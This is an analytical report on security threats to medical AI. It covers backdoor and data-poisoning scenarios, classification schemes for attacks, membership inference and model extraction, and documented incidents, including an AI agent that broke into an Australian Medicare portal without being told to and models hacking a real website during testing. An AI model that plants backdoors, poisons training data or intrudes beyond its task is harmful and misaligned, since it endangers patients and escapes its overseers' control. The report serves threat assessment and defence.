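Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one compromised vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. In their scenario, an attacker creates a backdoor by adding 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while the vendor is training a medical foundation model. The vendor sells the model to hospitals, each hospital fine-tunes it, and the backdoor survives in every copy.

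| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A small number of samples can plant a backdoor | Measured in laboratories, mostly outside medicine |
| The backdoor survives each hospital's fine-tuning | Measured for some backdoors, but not across hospitals |
| 50 to 200 institutions use the same model | Assumed, with no customer figures |
| The trigger appears in patients' data at many of them | Assumed |
| Detection takes more than a year | The researchers' own estimate |

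The team bases its medium confidence in this scenario on a single study of persistent backdoors and a comparison with SolarWinds. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly weakened with further training, so it is far from certain that a backdoor would survive in every hospital.

The SolarWinds attack is good evidence that one vendor can distribute malicious software to thousands of organisations. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 breach at Change Healthcare affected 192.7 million people. But neither incident involved a poisoned medical model, and the paper notes that threat models for clinical AI come mainly from laboratory demonstrations rather than recorded attacks.

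The number of institutions that install a compromised model can also be much larger than the number where it harms patients. A rough estimate of the second number is

institutions harmed = N × u × s × t,

where N is the number of customers, u is the share that install the compromised version, s is the share of those in which the backdoor survives, and t is the share of the remaining institutions where the trigger appears and causes harm. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers. If half install the compromised version, the backdoor survives in half of those, and the trigger causes harm in a tenth of the rest, the result is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 institutions. These shares are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones for a medical model.

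The trigger is the most doubtful step. An attacker using an artificial mark would have to get it into images at each hospital. A feature that many patients already have would reach more hospitals without further work, but it would be harder to plant and easier to detect, like the demographic trigger in the team's radiology example.

The claim is more convincing for a cloud service that all 200 institutions share. They would all receive the altered version at once, with no local fine-tuning to weaken the alteration. An attacker who changed a hosted chatbot's standing instructions wouldn't need a trigger, so every customer could get harmful answers the same day. Such an attack would probably not last long, because many clinicians could notice the same mistake. The vendor could also correct the shared copy for everyone, whereas hospitals with their own fine-tuned copies might each have to replace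 the model and fine-tune it again.

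## How the threats are classified

A team assessing the security of a telemedicine product is less likely to overlook an unfamiliar kind of attack if it works from a published classification scheme. Four schemes are especially relevant to medical AI. Each sorts attacks by a different criterion, so one attack can have several labels, and some attacks have no label in a given scheme.

### What each scheme sorts by

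The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates predictive AI, such as a glucose forecaster, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, which includes the confidentiality of the model. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting a model to produce harmful content, such as the drug recipe Mindgard obtained from Heidi. One technique can serve several goals, and the taxonomy's index lists prompt injection under all four. The March 2025 edition is current, but NIST plans to correct an error in its index.

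The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to ordinary cybersecurity schemes and exclude accidental errors.

ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts threats by the attacker's steps. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, which reached version 20 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes a tactic as the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting initial access, and a technique as the method used to achieve it. ATLAS changes quickly, so citations should give the version. According to the online guide *MITRE ATLAS*, version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques in October 2025, and version 5.4.0, from February 2026, had 84.

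Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. By these definitions, the hidden text in cancer images shows that a technique is feasible, and Mindgard's manipulation of Doctronic counts as a demonstration. The grade covers a technique's use in any industry, so a "realized" technique may not have been used against a clinic.

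Listing the steps of an attack can show where to intervene. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, sorts by type of weakness. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list for LLM applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

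1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the system needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (too few limits on how much people can use the model)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of standing instructions and similar material)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search that supplies documents to the model)
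10. Improper output handling

Practitioners voted on the threats, and OWASP compared their votes with 7,714 recorded incidents (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026), so the order is not a ranking by frequency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the counts would also be low if attackers seldom attempted prompt injection.

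OWASP has a separate list for agents, with categories such as goal hijacking, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning. Classifying an attack under these lists takes judgement. *Why Trust Your Agent?* classifies malicious text planted in a medical reference collection as prompt injection on the LLM list, because the text contained instructions, but as memory and context poisoning on the agent list. A planted document containing only false facts would be harder to classify.

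STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, sorts threats into six types of violation, whose initials form its name. It has no numbered editions. To apply it, a team diagrams the system and asks which violations could occur at each component and connection.

| Violation | Example in a glucose system |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's radio poses as the patient's sensor |
| Tampering | Someone changes a reading on its way to the phone |
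| Repudiation | Someone changes the dose settings and can deny it because the app keeps no log |
| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper reads the insulin log |
| Denial of service | A jammed connection leaves the app without readings |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient's account gains a clinician's power to change settings |

### Attacks that extract information from a model

Most of the attacks on medical AI described so far make a model give a wrong answer. NIST's privacy category also includes attacks that use a model's answers, without changing them, to learn secret information.

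In membership inference, an attacker who has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Training reduces the loss on the examples the model sees, so the loss on these examples tends to be lower than on new ones. One common method guesses that a record (x, y) was in the training data if

L(f(x; θ), y) < t,

where t is a threshold such as the average loss on the training examples. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare inherited disease. An employer who has a worker's scan and can confirm that it was in the training data learns her diagnosis. If the hospital trained the model on all its patients, the employer learns only that she was one of them. The method also makes mistakes, because a typical scan can have a low loss even if the model has never seen it.

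Model inversion uses a trained model to produce an example of one of its classes. In one version, the attacker starts with a blank image and adjusts the pixels until the model assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence. Vassilev and colleagues note that this produces images similar to the training data but cannot directly reconstruct the data. How much the image reveals depends on what the class represents. If a telemedicine app recognises patients by their faces at login, each class is one person, and the image may resemble that person. Inverting a melanoma classifier would produce something like a generic melanoma, which tells the attacker little about any patient.

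In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model. An attacker could open several accounts with an app that assesses moles, submit thousands of photographs and train another model on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one would take too much computation to be practical. But a less faithful copy can still be good enough for a transfer attack, in which a dishonest dermatologist, for example, tests altered images on the copy in private before submitting them to the real app.

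NIST's taxonomy classes model extraction (copying a model) as a privacy attack, although it need not reveal anything about a patient. The label describes what the company loses. OWASP puts extraction under unbounded consumption because the attacker exploits missing limits on use, and this category suggests a remedy, limiting the number of requests.

### One false glucose reading under every scheme

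In the earlier example, a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL but her app receives a reading of 210, so her pump delivers two unneeded units of insulin. Suppose the attacker did this by posing as her glucose monitor over Bluetooth.

| Scheme | Classification | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Integrity violation at deployment, through control of the model's input | The attacker never needed to touch the training data or parameters | The Bluetooth flaw |
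| ATLAS | A sequence from reconnaissance through access to impact | The points at which a defender could interrupt the attack | How dangerous the dose is |
| OWASP's LLM list | None, because the forecaster isn't an LLM | Nothing | The whole attack |
| STRIDE | Spoofing of the monitor and tampering with the reading | The connection that needs protection | What the model and pump do with the false value |

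The attack fits awkwardly into NIST's taxonomy. The closest category is evasion, NIST's term for attacks with adversarial examples. But here the model works properly, and the weakness is in the Bluetooth link, which falls under other schemes. A team that used only NIST's taxonomy might waste effort making the model more robust.

OWASP's LLM list applies if an LLM agent reads the glucose log and controls the pump. The agent's power to deliver insulin without approval could count as excessive agency, and its mistaken recommendation as misinformation. Prompt injection would be the wrong label because the number 210 contains no instruction. OWASP also began a list for conventional machine learning, but the online guide *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes it as a dormant draft.

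All four schemes are poor guides to how much harm an attack does. Raising this patient's reading by 10 mg/dL would probably do little, while raising it by 100 could kill her, yet both count as tampering and as integrity violations. STRIDE would also label as tampering a change to her step count that had no effect on her treatment. ATLAS ends with the attacker's impact, so an analyst can record that a patient came to harm, but the technique doesn't indicate how severe the harm was.

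A team therefore has to judge severity separately, which requires knowing the patient's true glucose, her sensitivity to insulin, the pump's limits and whether she is awake. Regulators' risk categories don't give the severity either, because they grade the product rather than the attack.

### Starting from the harm

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) start with what must not happen to the patient and work back to the causes. The method is based on an earlier one for preventing accidents. Analysts draw the system as a control structure, in which controllers, including people, give commands to the parts below them and receive information back. In the glucose system, the app controls the pump and receives readings of the patient's glucose.

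Hallajiyan and colleagues describe five steps, which apply to the glucose system as follows.

1. Identify the unacceptable losses. The patient dies or suffers a serious injury.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them. She has more insulin in her body than her glucose level can withstand.
3. Identify the control actions. The app recommends a dose, the pump delivers it, and a clinician changes the settings.
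4. Define when each action is unsafe. Delivering two units may be right at a true level of 210 mg/dL but is dangerous at 110. Withholding insulin can also be unsafe.
5. Set constraints that prevent the unsafe action from causing the loss. For example, the pump must not deliver a large correction unless a second, independent measurement agrees with the first.

The analyst then asks why the pump might deliver two units at a true level of 110. The app may have received a false reading because someone altered it on the Bluetooth link, malicious software changed it on the phone, or the patient's brother was wearing her sensor. The sensor may also have failed. The constraint in step 5 can prevent the overdose in all these cases, and the team doesn't have to decide which of them count as attacks.

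Covering accidents is useful because they are common. In a study cited by Mitra and colleagues, over 80% of the reported adverse events involving medical devices with machine learning concerned problems with acquiring data.

STPA-Sec doesn't estimate how likely each cause is, so a team can end up with a long list of unranked scenarios. The result also depends on which losses the team lists in step 1. A team that listed only physical injury would have no reason to consider membership inference, which can reveal a diagnosis without affecting anyone's treatment. A constraint may also be hard for patients to live with, for example if it requires them to prick a finger at three in the morning.

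Hallajiyan and colleagues consider the first three steps manageable for manufacturers, who know their products and how clinicians use them, but the last two require cybersecurity knowledge that many medical developers lack. Mitra and colleagues examined the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA and found that, for more than 65% of devices with machine learning, the summary gave no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Some manufacturers may have assessed security more thoroughly than their summaries show.

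### SAMD's results on five devices

Hallajiyan and colleagues' SAMD tool (May 2026) automates part of STPA-Sec. The analyst supplies a control structure and a description of the device. Two language-processing models search the device's documents for technologies such as Bluetooth or Windows, and the tool discards any term they return that doesn't appear in the text. It then retrieves up to ten of the most recent CVE entries for each technology. The tool uses GPT-4o to determine whether an attacker could use each flaw to feed the device false data, and then to write an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the impact on the patient.

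The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. It found all 30 technologies named in the documents, retrieved 165 CVE entries and selected 57 as relevant. The researchers checked the 57 by hand and confirmed 36, or 63.2%. Fourteen of the 36 flaws had no patch.

| Device | Flaws SAMD selected | Flaws confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav (insulin doses) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
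| ABMD (bone density from CT scans) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR (diabetic eye disease) | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 (embryo selection) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs (pulse and breathing) | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 57 | 36 | 32 |

The paper reports 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios. This is the average of the five devices' percentages, so KIDScore D3's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Across all 36 scenarios, 32 were correct, or about 89%. All four errors concerned IDx-DR, the device with the most flaws to analyse.

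Even 89% overstates how well SAMD would perform unattended, because GPT-4o wrote scenarios only for the 36 flaws that people had already confirmed as relevant. Without that check, it would have written 57 scenarios, 21 of them based on irrelevant flaws, and at most 32 of the 57 (56%) would have been sound.

The judges were also language models, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. This rule is strict, but the judges assessed whether the steps were consistent with the device and the CVE entry, and nobody carried out the attacks. In a preliminary comparison of three language models, the researchers paired a Linux operating system in IDx-DR with CVE-2019-0708, a Windows flaw. A security specialist would probably notice this mismatch, but a small medical company might not.

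SAMD may also miss relevant flaws. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 entries it had rejected and found none that were relevant, which they report as 100% recall in the sample. But the sample is small enough that up to about a dozen of the 108 could still be relevant (at the 95% confidence level). SAMD retrieves only the ten newest entries per technology, so it can also leave out old flaws that a clinic has never patched. Because it searches for published vulnerabilities in named products, it is poorly suited to identifying threats such as radio interference at a sensor or a patient lending her sensor to her brother.

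SAMD's clearest advantage is speed. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would need 5.5 hours to analyze IDx-DR, while SAMD took about three minutes. At their stated rates of 5 seconds per CVE entry and 12 seconds per scenario, it would take nearly nine minutes, but that is still much faster, even with an hour or two of specialist review. They recommend such a review and intend SAMD to support analysts, not replace them.

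### A fake patient on a video call

A woman joins a video appointment using software that gives her another patient's face and voice, and asks the doctor to renew an opioid prescription. This is spoofing in STRIDE. It isn't an attack on the clinic's AI under NIST's taxonomy, because she uses AI only as a tool to deceive the doctor. If a face-recognition model had admitted her to the appointment, fooling that model would be an integrity violation, even though the doctor would see the same face and might write the same prescription.

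If the caller uses her own name and face but invents the pain, she has not spoofed an identity, and an identity check would find nothing wrong. If an AI system interprets her account and recommends treatment, she has fed it false data about her condition. If she is one of the paid fake patients in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, the call is also part of a data-poisoning attack.

The label therefore depends on whom or what the caller deceives and what she wants, and the clinic may know neither when the call ends. STPA-Sec avoids some of this difficulty by starting with the unsafe action, which here is prescribing an opioid to someone whose identity or need nobody has confirmed. The clinic still needs different safeguards for the two callers, because checking identity may stop the impostor, while checking past prescriptions or arranging an examination is more likely to expose the invented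 pain.

### A prompt that later becomes training data

A user tells a medical chatbot that a drug's standard dose has tripled, gets it to agree, and rates the answer as excellent. She repeats this from many accounts. Months later, the chatbot's developer fine-tunes it on highly rated conversations, and the new version recommends the tripled dose to other patients.

When the attacker types her message, the attack is a direct prompt injection or a plain falsehood, depending on the wording, and it happens at inference. Once the company fine-tunes the model on that message, the attack is also data poisoning. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by stage, so this one belongs in two places. The attacker began with only query access, but she gained control over some of the training data because the company trained on users' conversations. OWASP's LLM list also splits the attack between two categories,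 prompt injection and data and model poisoning. ATLAS accommodates it more naturally because an attack in ATLAS can have many steps.

A precedent outside medicine is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated from its conversations with users. Vassilev and colleagues report that users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

Doctronic's false OxyContin dose persisted in a stored summary, and Mindgard's report doesn't show that anyone trained a model on it. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS has a technique for this, context poisoning of an agent's memory. Deleting the summary removes the false dose from later prompts, but if a company has already trained a model on a poisoned conversation, deleting the conversation leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The company then has to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it without the poisoned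 conversations, and it can do that only if it kept a record of which conversations it used.

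## What recorded attacks show about likelihood

A team can use published schemes to list the attacks a telemedicine product might face, but it needs records of past attacks to estimate how often they happen. Such records are plentiful for hospitals' ordinary computer systems but very scarce for medical AI.

### Possible, practical and observed

An attack is possible if it works under some conditions, even artificial ones. It is practical if someone has made it work on a real product with no more access than a real attacker could get. It is observed if someone has used it on a real target without permission. These categories are nearly the same as ATLAS's three grades of evidence.

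An attack can be practical without being observed, perhaps because nobody gains from it, and an observed attack can be out of reach for most attackers, for example if it took a government agency two years. A team therefore has to ask which of the three a record supports before using it to estimate likelihood.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attack on a model | Possible | Whether an attacker could get the same access |
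| CVE entry for a device | Possible | Whether anyone has used the flaw |
| Red-team report on a product | Practical | Whether real attackers try it |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws | Observed somewhere | Whether the victim was a clinic, or used AI |
| Company's breach notice | Observed theft or outage | Whether anyone altered patients' readings |
| Adverse-event report | Observed malfunction or injury | What caused it |
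| Survey or forecast | People's expectations | Whether the attack happens at all |

### Forty-four attackers

In August 2026, Rahi and colleagues published an analysis of attackers that targeted health care between 2017 and 2024. They identified 25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns. For each of these 44, they collected every technique that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue links to it, which gave 1,214 records covering 333 techniques.

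Each of the 1,214 records in this corpus pairs one attacker with one technique, so the total doesn't measure the number of attacks. A group that used stolen passwords would add one record whether it used them at one hospital or a hundred. Some records may not concern health care. The team included an attacker if a reliable source confirmed that it had targeted a health organisation, but then recorded all of that attacker's techniques, even any used only against banks.

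The team also selected 679 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, using the names of clinical products and the flaws that ATT&CK associates with the 44 attackers. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is linked to 188 of them. An entry in the catalogue is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but the victim may not have been a hospital.

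The paper's figures only weakly support its main claim about trends, which is that attackers have shifted towards stealth. Defence evasion, the category for avoiding detection, made up 15–20% of technique use in every year according to the abstract and results, but more than a quarter according to the discussion. The lower range fits the paper's list of techniques, where 67 of the 333 (20%) belong to that category. The share was already 19.0% in the first year, so it could have risen only slightly within that range.

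The paper also reports that initial access, the category for getting into a network, fell from 9.0% to zero, even though intruders still have to get in. The dating method is a more likely cause than the switch to stolen accounts that Rahi and colleagues suggest, because ATT&CK counts the use of stolen accounts as initial access too. The team dated each technique by when ATT&CK first listed an attacker that used it, and the corpus has only 15 initial access techniques. Once all 15 had appeared, later years would have had none left to count. The team acknowledges that its dates reflect when analysts documented an attacker, not when the attacker first used a technique.

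### Do these attackers inherit a path to clinical AI?

Rahi and colleagues argue that hospitals' existing attackers can already reach their AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The 44 attackers have targeted health organisations.
2. They get in and move around by ordinary means, such as stolen passwords, malicious attachments and flaws in software that faces the internet.
3. Clinical AI depends on the same networks, servers and accounts.
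4. ATLAS includes many of the same techniques among the ways to attack AI.
5. The attackers can therefore reach clinical AI without learning anything new.

The third step is the strongest, because an attacker who has the administrator's password for a cloud server can also compromise a glucose model running on it. The fourth step is much weaker than the size of the corpus suggests, because MITRE has published cross-references to ATLAS for only 33 of the techniques. The team matched the other 300 itself, by similarity of purpose, and describes these matches as weaker. Even among the paper's 23 widespread, high-priority techniques, only six have a cross-reference from MITRE.

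None of this shows that anyone has used the techniques on a clinical model. A ransomware gang that stole the administrator's password and reached the glucose model's server could alter the model, but such gangs normally lock the server and demand money. Rahi and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that AI systems inherit the techniques but not the same impact.

Their supply-chain example is the least supported by the evidence. Obtaining a software tool is one of the most common techniques in the corpus, and the paper attributes it to 14 attackers in one passage and 16 in another. The team links this technique to the danger of someone distributing a model with a backdoor in its weights. But attackers who download a hacking program have not tampered with a model, and their number doesn't show how many would.

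The argument therefore makes it credible that an intruder could reach a clinical model, but it includes no example of this happening and no figure for how often it does.

### Change Healthcare

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims and payments, shows how much harm an attacker can do without deceiving an AI model. According to Rahi and colleagues, the breach affected more than half the US population and cost US$2.4 billion. No recorded attack on medical AI has done comparable harm.

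Rahi and colleagues report that the US health department recorded 1,710 security incidents in the year to October 2024, 24% more than the year before. A company that runs a dosing app should therefore consider an outage or a theft of patients' data much more likely than a subtly altered dose. An outage can still hurt patients, because someone who relies on the app gets no recommendation while the server is down. An attacker can take the server down without knowing that it runs a medical model.

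### Faulty data in adverse-event reports

Manufacturers must report certain problems with medical devices to MAUDE, a public FDA database, and patients and clinicians may report others. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024 on devices with machine learning. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results, accounted for 60.7% of the reported problems. A false negative is an output, so the share for faulty inputs alone must be lower. Poor image quality was the largest category, with 421 entries.

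Many of these reports look the same as they would if an attacker had falsified the data. Users of Dario's glucose system reported high readings that disagreed with other meters or with a hospital's measurements. A 2019 report on the Zio AT heart monitor attributes a missed arrhythmia to a Bluetooth problem. Worn parts, software faults and weak signals are the obvious explanations. Mitra and colleagues don't suggest that anyone attacked these patients, but they caution that finding the root causes would take an in-depth investigation.

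People who report device problems can usually describe only what they noticed. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts reports into 27 broad kinds of device problem, one of which covers software. A nurse can choose the category for a reading that was too high, but she rarely has the device's firmware or a log of its radio traffic, so she could report an attack only if she already knew about it.

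The descriptions are often poor as well. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports linked to AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports were about two products. It found that much of the information was missing and much of the rest was inaccurate, vague or misleading.

No one can calculate a rate from the reports, either. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* rules out using the MAUDE database to measure how common any event is, because many events go unreported. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a blood-pressure treatment, notes that the database also doesn't include the number of devices in use. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for only 5.2% of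 the AI devices cleared up to July 2023. The rest may be safe or little used, or their users may not have reported problems.

FDA's records of recalls are more explicit about security. Mitra and colleagues describe one recall in the highest risk class, affecting more than 90,000 insulin-pump users, over a potential flaw involving the pumps' remote controllers. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because someone nearby might have connected to them wirelessly and changed the insulin delivery. Both recalls concern possible attacks, and Mitra and colleagues mention no patient who was attacked.

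### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI system broke into an Australian government health website. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released in November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

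The agent got the portal's server to run instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency responsible for the portal, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

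This was an observed intrusion by an AI agent into a health agency's computer, but it wasn't an attack on clinical AI, because the portal did not advise patients or calculate doses. Nobody had told the agent to break in, so the incident is weak evidence about what criminals intend.

The breach is better evidence of how easily an intrusion can go unnoticed, because the Australian agency learned of it from OpenAI, and a criminal would not have reported it. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing its agents' past activity, but did not email the agency until September 10, 83 days after the intrusion. The agency's staff noticed the email a day later and took the portal offline on September 15. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian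 government health portal*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

### Whether AI makes intrusion easier

Scott Dresen, the security chief of Corewell Health, a US hospital group, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that advanced models shorten the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, and make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs a compliance-software company, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that AI amplifies existing weaknesses rather than creating new risks. The two views are compatible, but they are opinions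 rather than measurements.

Break-ins by AI agents during tests are firmer evidence. Besides the break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes OpenAI models that testers had mistakenly connected to the internet. The models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test. Agents can evidently perform steps that used to require a skilled person. However, these were mostly powerful models in unusual test conditions, and nobody measured how much time or money they would save a criminal.

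The available counts of attacks on health care show little sign of a surge. Health organisations had an average of 43 attacks each in 2025, up from 40 in 2024, according to research by the security company Proofpoint cited in Infosecurity Magazine. The figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and they end before the incidents of 2026.

If AI made intrusion easier, it would help with some attacks on remote care more than others. An AI agent can search a cloud server, an app or a home router for flaws from anywhere in the world, but a radio attack on a patient's glucose sensor requires a transmitter within a few metres. Most intruders want money, so even where AI removes the technical obstacle, data theft and ransom would probably increase long before attacks that alter doses.

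Hospitals also worry about AI agents that their own staff bring in. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health-industry leaders for Imprivata, which sells digital security. In that survey, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports a survey for Semperis, another security company, in which 75% of health-care respondents expected AI-driven attacks on the systems that manage their users' identities. That figure measures expectations, and the expected attacks may not happen.

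Bettelheim gives one documented case of an unwanted agent. In 2024, a meeting assistant joined a call between hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. This breached the patients' confidentiality, though no attacker was involved. An approval process might have prevented the breach, but a defence against prompt injection would not have.

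### The attacks forecast for early 2026

In December 2025, The AI Journal warned that attacks on blood-pressure cuffs, glucose sensors, cardiac monitors and other home-monitoring equipment could increase in the first quarter of 2026. Becker's Physician Leadership summarises the warning in *The new cybersecurity risks facing telehealth in 2026* and adds that attackers have already altered readings to trigger false clinical actions or hide early warning signs. The article names no patient, product or date, so this claim can't count as an observed attack.

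Attackers had hit at least ten device makers in 2026 by early September, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The best-documented cases involved stolen data and disrupted business systems.

| Company | When | What happened | Effect on devices or patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stryker | March | Attackers disrupted its network and wiped employees' devices | Some surgeries postponed; reports of an outage in ECG transmission, which Stryker disputes |
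| Medtronic | April | Theft of patients' data from corporate systems | None on device safety, according to the company |
| iRhythm | June | Theft of data on at least 360,000 people | None on devices, according to the company |
| Boston Scientific | August | Disruption of ordering and shipping | Full scope unclear when the company disclosed the attack |

Only the Stryker attack fell in the first quarter, and the system in dispute, Stryker's Lifenet, is not for home monitoring. Ambulance crews use it to send ECGs to hospitals. *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals Lifenet had stopped working in most of the state. Stryker says the system stayed fully functional and some crews paused its use as a precaution. Paramedics could still describe the ECGs by radio, and the agency reported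 no effect on patient care. The postponed surgeries are clearer evidence that the attack affected patients. Fierce Biotech's *iRhythm hit by cyberattack that compromised patient data, says operations unaffected* attributes them to delivery delays.

The iRhythm breach came closest to the forecast, though it happened a few months later than predicted. The company makes the Zio patch, a heart monitor worn on the chest, and Mitra and colleagues include its Zio AT system among devices with machine learning. *Hundreds of thousands impacted by data breach at biosensor firm iRhythm* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders tricked their way into business applications hosted by other companies and downloaded names, insurance numbers and device serial numbers. According to iRhythm, they did not reach the clinical systems or the monitors.

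Medtronic, which makes glucose monitors and insulin pumps, also found no effect on its devices' ability to deliver treatment (Hughes, 2026, *Medtronic notifies impacted patients of data breach tied to April hack*). Both assurances come from the companies themselves. *Boston Scientific’s ordering, shipping disrupted in cyberattack* (Zipp, 2026) also relies on what Boston Scientific disclosed to investors.

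The forecast was therefore right that attackers would be interested in these companies, but none of these accounts confirms an altered reading from a home device, in the first quarter or later.

### Confirmed harm to a patient

No incident account or study cited so far describes a confirmed case of a patient harmed by an attack on a clinical AI model. These sources don't come from a systematic search for such cases, and one could exist in court files, a hospital's internal investigation or a confidential report to a regulator.

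The closest thing to a recorded attack on a health company's models is a claim about the drug company Novo Nordisk. In June 2026, a group calling itself Dragonfly claimed to have stolen 16 gigabytes of trained models, along with training data and source code, according to Help Net Security's *Another healthcare firm attacked days after Novo Nordisk breach* (2026). Novo Nordisk acknowledged that intruders had copied data from some clinical trials, but it has not publicly confirmed the theft of any models. If the claim is true, the thieves could study the models with full knowledge of their parameters. To carry out an attack, they would still have to find a product that used one of the models and a way to alter its inputs.

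The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks, because clinicians would probably have noticed many patients receiving absurd doses. It is much weaker evidence against rare, subtle ones. Nobody knows how likely it is that someone would recognise an attack and publish the finding, but if the chance were 1%, a hundred independent attacks would leave no public record 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

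To confirm a case, investigators would need the true reading, the reading the model received, evidence that a person changed it, and medical evidence that the resulting advice caused the harm. The true reading may be impossible to recover, or may survive only in a meter's memory until the meter overwrites it.

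## Defences and what each one stops

Makers and clinics can try to keep attackers out, detect manipulation, limit the damage or recover afterwards. They need a mixture of defences because each one works against only some attacks. For example, a Bluetooth link that rejects unauthorised devices does not protect an AI system from hidden text in a referral letter.

In the table, "tested" means at least one experiment on a medical model or its users has measured the defence's effect, which may have been small. "Argued" means the case for the defence rests on how it works. "Untested" means its proposers say they haven't evaluated it. A dash means the defence doesn't address that kind of attack.

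| Defence | Main purpose | Injected text | Altered images | False readings | Poisoned or tampered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated device data | Prevent | — | Argued | Argued | — |
| Adversarial training | Prevent | — | Tested | Argued | — |
| Plausibility checks | Detect | — | — | Tested | — |
| Second sensor | Detect | — | — | Argued | — |
| Filters for injected text | Detect | Tested | — | — | — |
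| Disagreement among models | Detect | — | — | — | Untested |
| Checking answers against a medical database | Detect | Argued | — | — | Tested |
| Clinician review | Detect | Tested | Tested | Argued | Argued |
| Limited permissions for agents | Limit damage | Tested | — | — | Argued |
| Clinical values inserted by ordinary software | Limit damage | Untested | — | — | — |
| Fixed dose limits | Limit damage | Argued | — | Argued | Argued |
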